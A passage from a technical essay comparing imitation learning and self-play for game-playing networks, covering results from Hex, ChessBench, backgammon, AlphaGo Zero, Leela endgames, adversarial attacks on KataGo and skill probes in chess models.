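Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, compared two kinds of label from the same expert. They used Hex, a game in which players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board, which in this case was 9 by 9. The expert was a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and played the move it had tried most often. The training set had 100,000 positions, each from a different game that a faster version of the search had played.

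One network learned from the chosen move alone, and the other from the share of the 10,000 simulations that went to each move. Suppose the search tried move A in 51% of its simulations, move B in 47%, and other moves in 2%, but a network predicts 47% for A and 51% for B. Compared with predicting the shares exactly, this mistake adds 0.082 to the penalty if the label is the chosen move, but only 0.0033, or 25 times less, if the label is the full distribution. Training on the full distribution therefore puts more weight on correcting mistakes in positions where the search strongly preferred one move.

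The networks' top choices differed from the expert's move about equally often, in 47.0% of positions for the network trained on chosen moves and 47.7% for the network trained on the full distribution. But the full-distribution network was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points, an expected score of about 57% against the other network. No positions from the network's own play had been relabeled at that point, so the gain came from the labels.

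Anthony and colleagues attribute the gain to cost-sensitivity: the network gives up some accuracy where the choice of move hardly matters to gain accuracy where it does. The full distribution also contains information about every move the search considered, which could help the network even without this trade-off. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

It does show that a bound based on disagreement reveals little about such networks. At a disagreement rate of 47%, Tε is about 19 over 40 moves, but a player can lose at most one point. The exact probability of departing from the expert is no more informative, because if disagreements were independent, a network would follow the expert for all 40 moves in only about one game in a hundred billion. The bound would also rank the two networks in the wrong order, because the stronger one disagrees with the expert slightly more often.

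The bound Tε guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 points in 40 moves only if the disagreement rate is at most 0.25%. No network could reach that rate if the expert breaks ties between equally good moves in a way that the position doesn't reveal. Foster and colleagues' result for experts that choose at random handles ties better. It depends on how much the expert's moves vary in value, and this variation is zero if the expert chooses only among equally good moves. But the learner then has to match the expert's probabilities for all its moves, and the bound still doesn't distinguish a harmless departure from a lost game.

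### Ordinary games with Stockfish's scores

The strongest practical evidence for the view comes from ChessBench. Ruoss and colleagues extracted about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million Lichess games played in February 2023. For each legal move in each position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning, called the move's action-value. Producing all 15.3 billion labels would have taken a single machine 8,864 days. The largest network had 270 million parameters in 16 layers. It predicted the action-value of each legal move and played the move with the highest prediction.

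The network never trained on its own games, yet it became a strong player. Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament and also tested the players on 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move in the sequence was correct:

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| ChessBench network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| ChessBench network, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
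| ChessBench network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero's policy network, without search | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Stockfish, with the settings used for the labels | 2711 | 99.8% |

Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions also occurred in training, so the network had not memorized the answers. More games also helped, because networks of 7 million parameters or more began to memorize a training set of 10,000 games but not one of 100,000. The largest network was still 412 points behind Stockfish, which gives it an expected score of about 9% against it. Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether larger networks and more data would close this gap.

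Their comparison between copying Stockfish's best move and predicting a position's score used 9-million-parameter networks, and it included a third network that predicted action-values. The Elo ratings below are relative to the network that copied the best move:

| Label | Data from 1 million games | 40 million labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the position | +257 | +264 |
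| Action-value | +492 | +252 |

Trained on the same games, the action-value network had about 30 times as many labels as the others, because a typical position has about 30 legal moves. When all three had the same number of labels, its advantage over the position-score network disappeared, but both still beat the move-imitation network by more than 250 points. Ruoss and colleagues think the move-imitation network did worse because a best move alone contains less information than a score. They suspect that training on a full distribution over moves would largely close the gap, but they did not test this. In Hex, training on the full distribution added only 50 points, though that was a different game with far less data.

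Part of the gap may come from differences in computation rather than labels. The move-imitation network runs once per position to choose a move. The networks that predict scores run once for every legal move, and the position-score network takes as input the board after that move. They therefore use roughly 30 times as much computation to choose a move, and the comparison did not control for this.

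More accurate labels made little difference. When Ruoss and colleagues increased Stockfish's time per label from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds, the resulting network solved 83.3% of a smaller set of puzzles, compared with 84.0% before. So the benefit came from the kind of labels rather than their accuracy, at least once the engine was already much stronger than the network.

One weakness of the large networks clearly came from the labels. Ruoss and colleagues gave every forced checkmate a score of 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty. In a winning position, the network could therefore switch between plans without finishing the game, and it sometimes drew or even lost. They worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network scored all five above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this. The network's Lichess ratings therefore include a little help from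 a search program. Training on the network's own positions would not have fixed this weakness in finishing games if the labels had stayed the same.

The choice of positions may still matter despite the success on ChessBench, because its positions come from games by Lichess players of many strengths, who make a lot of mistakes. Their games contain dropped pawns, exposed kings and lost pieces, along with the positions that follow. A network that drops a pawn may well reach a type of position it has seen thousands of times, with Stockfish's scores attached. The action-values extend the coverage further, since Stockfish also scored the terrible moves that nobody played.

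Ruoss and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of training positions matters a great deal. Training on positions at their natural frequencies, with the same kind of labels, reduced agreement with Stockfish and cut the share of puzzles solved from 83.3% to 49.9%. Switching the labels from action-values to best moves lowered that share only to 65.7%. A direct test of the view would be to train one network on games between strong engines and another on games between ordinary players, using the same number of positions and Stockfish's scores for both. Ruoss and colleagues trained only on ordinary players' games.

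## The view that self-play supplies the missing positions, and its limits

If the choice of training positions matters as much as the ChessBench results suggest, self-play is an obvious source of better ones. Nobody has to identify in advance which positions are missing from the game records, because the network should reach them through its weak play.

Consider a chess network that tends to take a certain pawn with its bishop, even though a pawn advance then traps the bishop. The argument for self-play goes as follows:

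1. The network keeps taking the pawn in its own games, so positions with the trapped bishop enter its training data about as often as the network causes them.
2. The opponent is equally strong, so it wins the bishop in at least some of these games. A beginner might miss the pawn advance, and a far stronger player would win with or without it.
3. The labels reflect the damage. If the label is the game's result, taking the pawn leads to more losses. If the label comes from a search, the search finds the pawn advance and prefers another move.
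4. Training on these labels makes the network take the pawn less often. It now loses for other reasons, and its next games supply examples of those.

The second step is the most doubtful, because the opponent is a copy of the learner. If the network gives the pawn advance a very low probability, neither side plays it, the bishop gets away, and the labels make the capture look like a free pawn. How well self-play works therefore depends on how often the two sides overlook the same moves.

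### Who plays the games

Expert Iteration, the method Anthony and colleagues developed for Hex, follows these steps closely. The expert is a search program, and the apprentice is a network that imitates it. In each round, the apprentice plays itself, the expert searches from one position per game, and a new apprentice trains on the expert's choices. The new apprentice then guides the expert's search, which makes the expert stronger in the next round. Anthony and colleagues point out that if the expert did not improve, the version of their method that keeps all earlier data would be DAgger.

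The improvement can be large. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one, although running the network halved the search's speed. Doubling the simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%. Networks from late in training comfortably beat the search programs that had served as experts earlier.

Anthony and colleagues also compared Expert Iteration with REINFORCE, the method behind AlphaGo's second policy network. Both methods started from the same network and used the learner's own games, but Expert Iteration learned faster and produced stronger networks. The choice of labels therefore matters even when the positions come from self-play. Anthony and colleagues attribute the advantage to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so keeps the network from learning moves that work only against its current opponent.

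*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which uses the same idea but was invented independently. In 2017, it started from random play and used no human games. Before each move, a search ran 1,600 simulations, and the network learned to predict both the share of simulations that went to each move and the winner of the game. AlphaZero later applied the method to chess, and Leela Chess Zero reproduces it.

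In the Hex experiments, the raw network played the games and the search only supplied labels. In AlphaGo Zero, as in Leela, the search also chose the moves, so the games may lack the positions that follow the raw network's own mistakes. In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while its raw network had 3,055. With that gap, the raw network's expected score against the full program is about one point in 200,000 games. The training games used searches of only about 0.4 seconds, so the gap there was probably smaller.

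### Backgammon with and without a teacher

Gerald Tesauro built two backgammon programs that seem to offer a direct comparison. Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon, described in Tesauro (1995), *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, learned from games against itself. After each move, temporal difference (TD) training shifted the network's earlier estimates of the result toward its latest one, and at the end of the game it shifted them toward the actual result.

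Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning, and after the next move gives White only 45%. Training lowers the first estimate and, to a lesser degree, the ones before it. Tesauro multiplied the correction by 0.7 for each step back, so an estimate from five moves earlier receives about 17% of it. A bad result can therefore eventually count against the move that caused it, even though no one labels that move a mistake.

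The two programs did not start with the same information. Neurogammon's input included hand-made features that encoded expert concepts, while the first self-play networks received only the number of pieces at each location. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, made a cleaner comparison by training identical networks with identical inputs. One learned from self-play and the other from a human expert's preferred moves. Both then played 10,000 games against Gammontool, the conventional program that Tesauro and Sejnowski had also used:

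| Player | Input | Source of training | Wins against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best self-play network | Board only | Its own games | 66.2% |
| Best expert-trained network | Board only | Expert's preferred moves | 59.4% |
| Neurogammon | Board and hand-made features | Expert games | 65% |

The self-play network won 55% of 10,000 games against the expert-trained one and 50% against Neurogammon. The expert-trained network, though weaker, again matched the expert's move more often in 500 test positions. When Tesauro gave a self-play network Neurogammon's features as well, it won 71% against Gammontool and was still improving when the 1992 paper went to press.

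Tesauro suggests that an imitator can reach positions it cannot handle. His expert-trained networks copied a style based on blocking the opponent, which often led to complicated positions that they evaluated badly. The self-play networks preferred to run and attack, and learned to handle the positions this style produced. This problem differs from compounding error because a network can make exactly the expert's moves and still reach a position that only the expert can play well.

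The comparison doesn't isolate the choice of positions. The best self-play network trained on about 200,000 games, which at 50 to 60 moves each is at least 10 million positions, while the expert-trained network had just over 15,000. The labels also differed, since the self-play network learned from later estimates and results and the expert-trained network learned from preferences among moves. Tesauro thought that a network could probably also learn by temporal differences from a large number of games between two fixed players. Training a network this way on 200,000 expert games would have provided the missing control, but he reports no such experiment.

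Backgammon suits self-play because the dice lead even a player with fixed habits into different positions each game. A chess network that always played its top choice against itself would repeat the same game. But Tesauro warned that a network adapting to its own play could settle into a strategy that is consistent but not optimal, especially when the best move depends on what the opponent will do. He also noted that such a network may meet a different distribution of positions against other players, another case of covariate shift.

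TD-Gammon later played some of the best humans in the world. Version 1.0 lost by 13 points over 51 games in 1991, and version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games. By then the program also used hand-made features and a short search, so these results show what self-play could achieve with those additions.

### Go with and without human games

Silver and colleagues trained a second network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games from the KGS server. It predicted 60.4% of the human moves in its test set, better than any earlier network, and at first it was also the stronger player. Within 24 hours of training, however, AlphaGo Zero was beating it, although AlphaGo Zero remained worse at predicting human moves. This comparison has the same difficulty as the one in backgammon:

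| | Backgammon | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the imitator | Expert's preferred moves | Human moves and game results |
| Labels in self-play | Later estimates and game results | Search's distribution over moves and game results |
| Data for the imitator | About 15,000 positions | KGS records |
| Data in self-play | About 200,000 games | 4.9 million games in three days |
| Teacher of the imitator | One human expert | KGS players |
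| Teacher in self-play | None | A search that grows stronger |

In Go, the strength of the teacher may matter most. A network that copied KGS players perfectly would play like them, while AlphaGo Zero's network copied a search that kept improving. One could test how much the positions contribute by having the finished AlphaGo Zero search relabel the KGS positions and training a network on those labels. Silver and colleagues do not report such a test.

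AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. It also used hand-made inputs and an older way of evaluating positions, so the result does not show that starting from human games did any harm.

Leela's networks suggest that a strong network need not play its own training games. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) explain that Leela has T networks, which learn by self-play, and J networks, which learn from the recorded games of T networks. The J networks are stronger, and Leela uses them in tournaments. Haque and colleagues don't say how else the two families differ, and a difference in size, for example, could explain the gap. Still, the J networks show that a network can play strongly without generating its own training games, although in Leela's case it depends on records of another network's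 self-play.

### Coulom's objection

In a reply to Whittington, Rémi Coulom gave a reason to doubt that self-play supplies the missing positions. Early in training, both sides blunder often, but training soon discards those games. The program then learns only from games between strong players, although its search still has to refute bad moves. Coulom called this a fundamental flaw of the AlphaZero approach and said he had not yet found a good way around it.

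AlphaGo Zero's training fits his description. The network trained only on the latest 500,000 games. The program played 4.9 million games in three days, so at a constant rate each game would drop out of the training set after about seven hours. Silver and colleagues write that after three hours the program focused on capturing stones, much like a human beginner, so most of the games played at that level would have been gone by hour eleven. A new network also had to beat the current best in more than 55% of 400 games before it could generate the self-play games.

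A search examines many bad moves and their refutations, but AlphaGo Zero's developers stored only the positions that occurred in the game itself. If a chess program trained this way rejects a move that leaves its queen hanging because the search finds the capture, the capture never becomes a training example. AlphaGo Zero also resigned clearly lost games, except in a random 10% that it played to the end, so its data contained relatively few late positions in which one side was far ahead. Whittington reported that Leela's policy was often poor in such positions with little or no search, and he also guessed that they were rare in training.

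Coulom's own example was the ladder, a capturing sequence in Go that can run across the whole board. Beginners learn ladders early, but Silver and colleagues were surprised to find that AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. This is consistent with the objection, because strong players avoid starting a ladder that fails. Another possible explanation is that ladders are hard for a network to calculate however many examples it receives, because the outcome can depend on a stone at the far end of the board.

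### Leela's mistakes in simple endgames

Chess endgames with very few pieces allow a more systematic test, because tables of perfect play exist for them. In nontrivial endgames with three or four pieces, Haque and colleagues examined every legal position where a wrong move could change the result. Strong players would rarely reach most of these positions. The researchers counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

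They tested a strong Leela network from 2021, first on its own and then with a search of 400 simulations. With three pieces on the board, the raw network made only five mistakes and the search made none. The results with four pieces were:

| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes by the raw network | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
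| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

Overall, Leela's raw network made a mistake in 0.23% of positions, or about one in 430. With search, the rate fell to about one in 29,000. Leela played nearly all of these positions correctly even though strong players avoid them, so Coulom's objection can't mean that self-play leaves a network unable to handle such positions.

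However, the positions are easier than they may sound. A network from the same training run avoided mistakes in 90% of them after only 60 updates from random play. The strong raw network would also spoil the result in about 9% of endgames with 40 such decisions, if its mistakes were independent and as common as in the full set.

Haque and colleagues also grouped the positions by how many moves they were from checkmate. The raw network made more mistakes at distances that contained fewer positions, as one would expect if rare positions caused the errors. But the researchers counted how many positions exist at each distance, not how often they came up in Leela's self-play, which they left for future work. Positions at unusual distances might also be harder.

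Search repaired most of the mistakes, but it relies on the value output, which comes from the same training. In one position, the raw network correctly gave a winning pawn move a higher probability (0.356) than a king move that only draws (0.348). But its value output rated the position after the king move higher, and the search chose the king move until it had run more than 2,000 simulations. In another position, the policy and value outputs both favored a drawing move, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a win. A small search can therefore replace a correct move with a worse one if the value output misjudges a position.

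Backgammon programs also have trouble with strange positions. In one from a 2015 game, eXtreme Gammon chose a move that its human opponent considered ridiculous. Another program, GNU Backgammon, ranked the best move in that position 49th before looking ahead. Its default settings allowed a deeper search of only the top 16 moves, so it never searched the best one further. After a user raised the limit to 50, the program ranked that move first. The failure resembles Whittington's queen capture, which his search seldom tried, but the error was small, since the new first choice was only 0.026 points better than the old one. A single position is weak evidence about self-play, and GNU Backgammon's developers may have used other training data.

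### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

The strongest evidence of shared blind spots comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play in the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They trained an adversary only on its games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network during its own search but could not read or change the network's weights.

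Their first adversary got KataGo's raw network to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this by restricting when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a second adversary against the protected program. It led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. (In Go, a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it.) KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

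The second adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the protected raw network. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won most games. KataGo is far stronger than any human at 4,096 visits (roughly, simulations) per move, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unprotected program at that setting. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it won 72% of 50 games.

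The same adversary loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats the best professionals. In theory, some idealized forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently hadn't done so. The problem with the second step of the argument for self-play is that when KataGo plays itself, both sides misjudge the ring. Neither side tries to capture it, so KataGo can't learn from these games that the ring is in danger.

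Compounding error does not explain these losses well. KataGo misjudges one type of position for most of the game, rather than making one mistake that causes others, and it reaches such positions because an opponent works toward them. The adversary had to train for this, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. People can also learn the method. One of the authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS.

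### Attempts to defend KataGo

Adding the missing positions to self-play did not remove the weakness, which suggests that missing positions were not the only cause. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of self-play games from positions where such an attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

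Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first was KataGo's own program of special starting positions, which had by then grown to a few tenths of a percent of games. In the second, an adversary and KataGo took turns improving for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games in each round against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained it from scratch by self-play. New adversaries beat all three:

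| Defended program | New adversary's method | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
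| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then has to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network has an input that marks such forbidden moves. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The defenses did help. The separately trained adversary that beat the nine-round network in 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources, but the defense doesn't carry over to new attacks. The adversaries used rings of slightly different sizes with different stones inside, all of which human players find about equally easy to handle.

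This goes against the simplest version of the missing-positions view. The nine-round network had trained on many games in which the safety of a ring decided the result, and it still misjudged new rings. Forgetting does not explain this either, because games from all the earlier rounds were still in its training data and it beat all of the earlier adversaries. It seems to have learned particular kinds of ring but not the general principle that would cover them all.

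KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn to judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large groups. The transformer's losses are evidence against blaming convolution. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because playing an opponent of the same strength that judges positions the same way may discourage exploration. They did not test this, and they leave open the possibility that the problem lies in deep learning more generally. They also cite a part-convolutional, part-transformer network that other researchers trained on existing games instead of self-play. It was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable to rings, so imitation evidently does not avoid the weakness.

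### Random moves, varied openings and pools of opponents

One reply to Coulom is to deliberately add bad moves to the training games. H. G. Muller, another forum member, proposed adding games in which a strong player easily beats a weak one, or replacing one move in a game between strong players with a random move. Whittington asked what result to assign such a game, and whether one random move in about 80 would be enough.

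The final result is a fair label for positions after the random move, since both players are trying to win from there. It is misleading for positions before the move, so a builder could leave those out.

A rough estimate helps with the second. If in one position out of ten, one of the 30 legal moves gives check with a queen that the opponent can capture for free, then playing one random move per game would produce this blunder in about one game in 300. With 80 positions per game, that is one position in 24,000, about 40 times the one in a million assumed earlier for ordinary records. Random moves could therefore supply many more examples of single-move blunders, but they would almost never produce KataGo's rings, which an opponent has to build over many moves.

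AlphaGo Zero already used some randomness. For the first 30 moves of each game, it chose moves in proportion to how often the search had tried them, so a move that received 16 of the 1,600 simulations had a 1% chance of being played. After that, it always played the most-tried move. Its developers also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities, with a weight of 25%, so that the search might try any move. But they added the noise only at the current board position, not at later positions inside the search. If the search wrongly rated a queen blunder as a good move, the noise could help it find the capture one move deeper only after a player had made the blunder in a game.

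Another option is to vary the starting positions, as KataGo does with its special positions. Tesauro's backgammon experiments suggest that starting positions can matter even for situations that arise in normal games. Many backgammon games end in a race, in which the two sides have passed each other and can no longer hit or block. His network that learned from complete games chose the expert's move in only about 65% of racing positions. Networks that started every game from a random racing position did substantially better, though part of their advantage may come from specialization, since they learned only races.

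Training on more unusual positions can also use capacity that a network needs for ordinary ones. Whittington raised this worry, and some backgammon programmers reportedly found that training on strange positions made their networks worse elsewhere. KataGo's developers kept the share of special positions small to preserve its normal strength. Tseng and colleagues used a much larger share of games against adversaries because they were willing to give up some of that strength.

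Another forum member suggested keeping more old games and playing against older versions of the network. Anthony and colleagues ran a small test of the first idea in their Hex experiments. A network trained on all the data so far seemed marginally stronger than one trained only on the latest 243,000 expert moves. However, the test measured general strength rather than the ability to punish bad moves.

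Older versions of the same network may share its blind spots, so some researchers prefer a pool of opponents that play differently from one another. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both recommend such methods. One such method, policy-space response oracles, repeatedly trains a new player to beat a mixture of the players already in the pool. In principle, a player that captures rings could arise in the pool and force the others to learn a defense. Neither group tried this on KataGo. The closest experiment was the nine rounds of attack and defense, in which training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

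## Do mistakes lead to more mistakes? Tests in unfamiliar positions

The arguments for DAgger and for self-play both depend on the assumption that a network plays worse once its own mistakes have led it into unfamiliar positions. Several researchers have tested chess networks in such positions, and the networks usually do play worse. It is harder to establish why, because an unfamiliar position may also be a difficult one, and a network that receives the earlier moves as input may respond to those moves as well as to the position.

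### Games that start with 20 random moves

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks on the text of 16 million Lichess games. Each network receives the moves so far as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. This is behavior cloning one character at a time, without a board or any rules as input. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, produced legal moves 99.8% of the time. It was not repeating memorized games, since all 100 games in a sample differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

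Karvonen used linear probes to find out what the networks compute. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes its input. For the larger network, probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network of the same design. The input contained no ratings, so the network had learned to estimate the players' strength from their moves, presumably because a player's strength helps to predict the next move.

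The networks then played 5,000 games in each of several settings against Stockfish at its lowest level, which has a rating of roughly 1300. In half of the settings, the games began with 20 random moves. Karvonen also tried to change how strongly the networks played by altering their activations. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 games between weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a list of numbers, called a skill vector, that he could add to the activations or subtract from them during play. The win rates below count a draw as half a win:

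| Network and start | Unaltered | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 50 million parameters, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 25 million parameters, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The larger network's win rate fell by 53 percentage points, to 16.7%, after 20 random moves. Those moves may well leave one side far ahead, but they should favor each side about equally often. Lopsided positions would therefore move the win rate toward 50%, so they can't explain the drop.

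Adding the skill vector recovered about half of the loss. For the larger network, the gap between normal and random starts shrank from about 420 Elo points to about 215 when the vector was added for both kinds of start. For the smaller network, it shrank from about 290 to 170. Karvonen reports the best result from a range of settings, so these gains are probably a little too high. But with 5,000 games per setting, chance would rarely move a win rate by more than one or two percentage points, and the larger network's win rate rose by 26.

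### Random moves as a sign of weak players

A vector made from ordinary games undid much of the fall, which suggests that unfamiliar positions were not the only cause. Karvonen proposes another explanation. The network's task is to predict what the players will do next, and players who have just made 20 senseless moves are probably weak, so a good predictor should predict more weak moves, even if it could have found better ones.

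This explanation, which one could call inferred weakness, can be written as a formula. Let h be the moves so far, s the current position and k the player's skill level. The network's probability for move a is then

p(a | s, h) = Σ p(k | h) × p(a | s, k),

where the sum runs over the skill levels. Bad moves in the record change the first factor, the estimate of skill, and this changes the prediction even if the position is perfectly ordinary.

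For example, suppose half of all players are strong and blunder on 1% of their moves, and the other half are weak and blunder on 10%. Before seeing any moves, the right prediction is a blunder rate of 5.5%. After one blunder, the probability that the player is weak is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, and the predicted rate rises to 9.2%. After two blunders, it is 9.9%. A network that chose its moves according to these probabilities would blunder more often after each blunder, so its errors would compound even in familiar positions.

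However, the blunder rate can't rise above the weak players' 10%, whereas a network that fails in unfamiliar positions could do worse than any player in its records. More games of the same kind also wouldn't help, because the prediction is already correct for human games and additional data would only make it more precise.

The mistake is to apply this prediction to the network's own moves. A human's blunder is evidence about that human's skill, but a move the program picks itself is no evidence about a human player, because no human chose it. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyzes this error for sequence models in general, and argues that a model should treat its own actions as interventions, which can affect what happens next but reveal nothing about hidden facts that were already settled. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) calls the error auto-suggestive delusion.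 It points out that a model can first learn a game's structure from recordings, and that a little further training on the right distribution of actions can then remove the delusion.

Two of Karvonen's other results support the idea that the network plays worse because it infers that the players are weak. When he applied the skill probe to 4,000 games with random starts, it classified 99.4% of them as low skill. In games from the normal starting position, subtracting the skill vector reduced the larger network's win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%, below its rate after random moves. A shift toward weak play can therefore lower the win rate this much without a strange opening, although subtracting the vector may also have harmed the network in other ways.

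Neither result is conclusive. The probe could output only two labels, and Karvonen had trained it on the middle of ordinary games, so its label for a random game may be unreliable. The vector closed only about half of the Elo gap. The rest could come from unfamiliar positions, a vector that corrects the skill estimate imperfectly, or both.

A network that imitates weak players can also play only so badly, because models of human play such as *Otter* favor the most common move. If ten weak players blunder in ten different ways while five others find the obvious recapture, the recapture is the most common move. For players rated below 1100, the move actually played was among *Otter*'s top five predictions 86% of the time, so the model usually ranked that move highly even when its first choice was wrong. A network that always plays its top choice should therefore copy only the blunders that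 many weak players share.

### What Maia-2 retains at low ratings

Shared blunders are common. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves. Because Maia-2 takes the players' ratings as an input, they could change the rating while keeping the position and the network's weights fixed. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2's top choice is a blunder at the lowest rating but is the best move at some higher rating and at every rating above that.

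Researchers trained probes on Maia-2's activations to test whether it loses information about the board when it plays at a lower level. The probes detected 172 features of a position, such as whether a piece has more attackers than defenders or whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. They were about 96% accurate at every rating level, typically varying by about half a percentage point between levels. Probes trained on activations at the highest rating were still right 93% of the time when tested on activations at the lowest. So Maia-2's activations at a low rating still indicate that a piece is under threat, even when its chosen move leaves the piece to be captured.

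Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the activations into move probabilities and contains 8.2% of the parameters. At ratings below 1200, the share of positions in which the network chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It rose to 80.0% when they trained the new layer only on activations at the highest rating, so the improvement didn't require training on low-rating activations. In another experiment, they left the weights unchanged and amplified the internal features most closely associated with the relevant threat. This raised the share to 42.7%, while amplifying randomly chosen features raised it only to 16.3%.

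The 82.8% overstates how well a repaired Maia-2 would play. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each of 71 features. They trained and tested each layer only on positions where its feature was present and the best move dealt with it. A layer for an underdefended piece on e5, for example, could learn that capturing on e5 is usually right. On positions chosen for other features, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original layer in every rating band except the lowest. The probe results don't have this problem, but they cover only features visible on the current board, so they don't show whether Maia-2 retains the ability to calculate several moves ahead.

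Maia-2 also receives the rating as an input instead of inferring it, so the experiment does not directly test inferred weakness. It does make the explanation more plausible. A skill vector can restore Karvonen's networks only if they still compute what stronger play requires, and Maia-2 is a clear example of a network that computes such information even when it plays weak moves. But Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 solves at higher ratings, so the results don't show whether this also happens in positions that it misplays at every rating.

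### A network that sees only the board

Testing a network that has no way to infer weakness, and no reason to, can separate the effect of unfamiliar positions from that of inferred weakness. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained such a network in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. It has 270 million parameters, like the largest ChessBench network, but it learned to copy Stockfish's best move instead of predicting a score for each move. Its input is the board, castling rights and a few counters, without the earlier moves. The target move is always Stockfish's choice, whoever played the game, so estimating the players' skill would not help the network predict it.

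Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, or two bishops on squares of the same color. Such positions arise when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece. They made up only 0.43% of the data. The researchers then tested the network on the kinds of position they had removed, on shuffled starting positions, and on artificial boards where White has up to 15 knights and four rooks:

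| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's top move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same color | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Fischer random starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

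The network had clearly learned most of the rules in a general form. In 1,000 positions from the removed kinds of puzzles, it made only four illegal moves, all with a piece that was shielding its own king from attack.

The agreement figures are harder to interpret because positions differ in how many good moves they have. A puzzle usually has only one, so a miss is a real mistake, and agreement in puzzles fell by less than three points. A player with an extra queen, or with 15 knights against a bare king, can often win in many ways, so the network could often choose a different move from Stockfish and still play well. From the Fischer random starts, the network matched Stockfish's first choice only 22.7% of the time, but its move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time. The top-ten figure is not very informative either, since such a position has at most about 20 legal moves.

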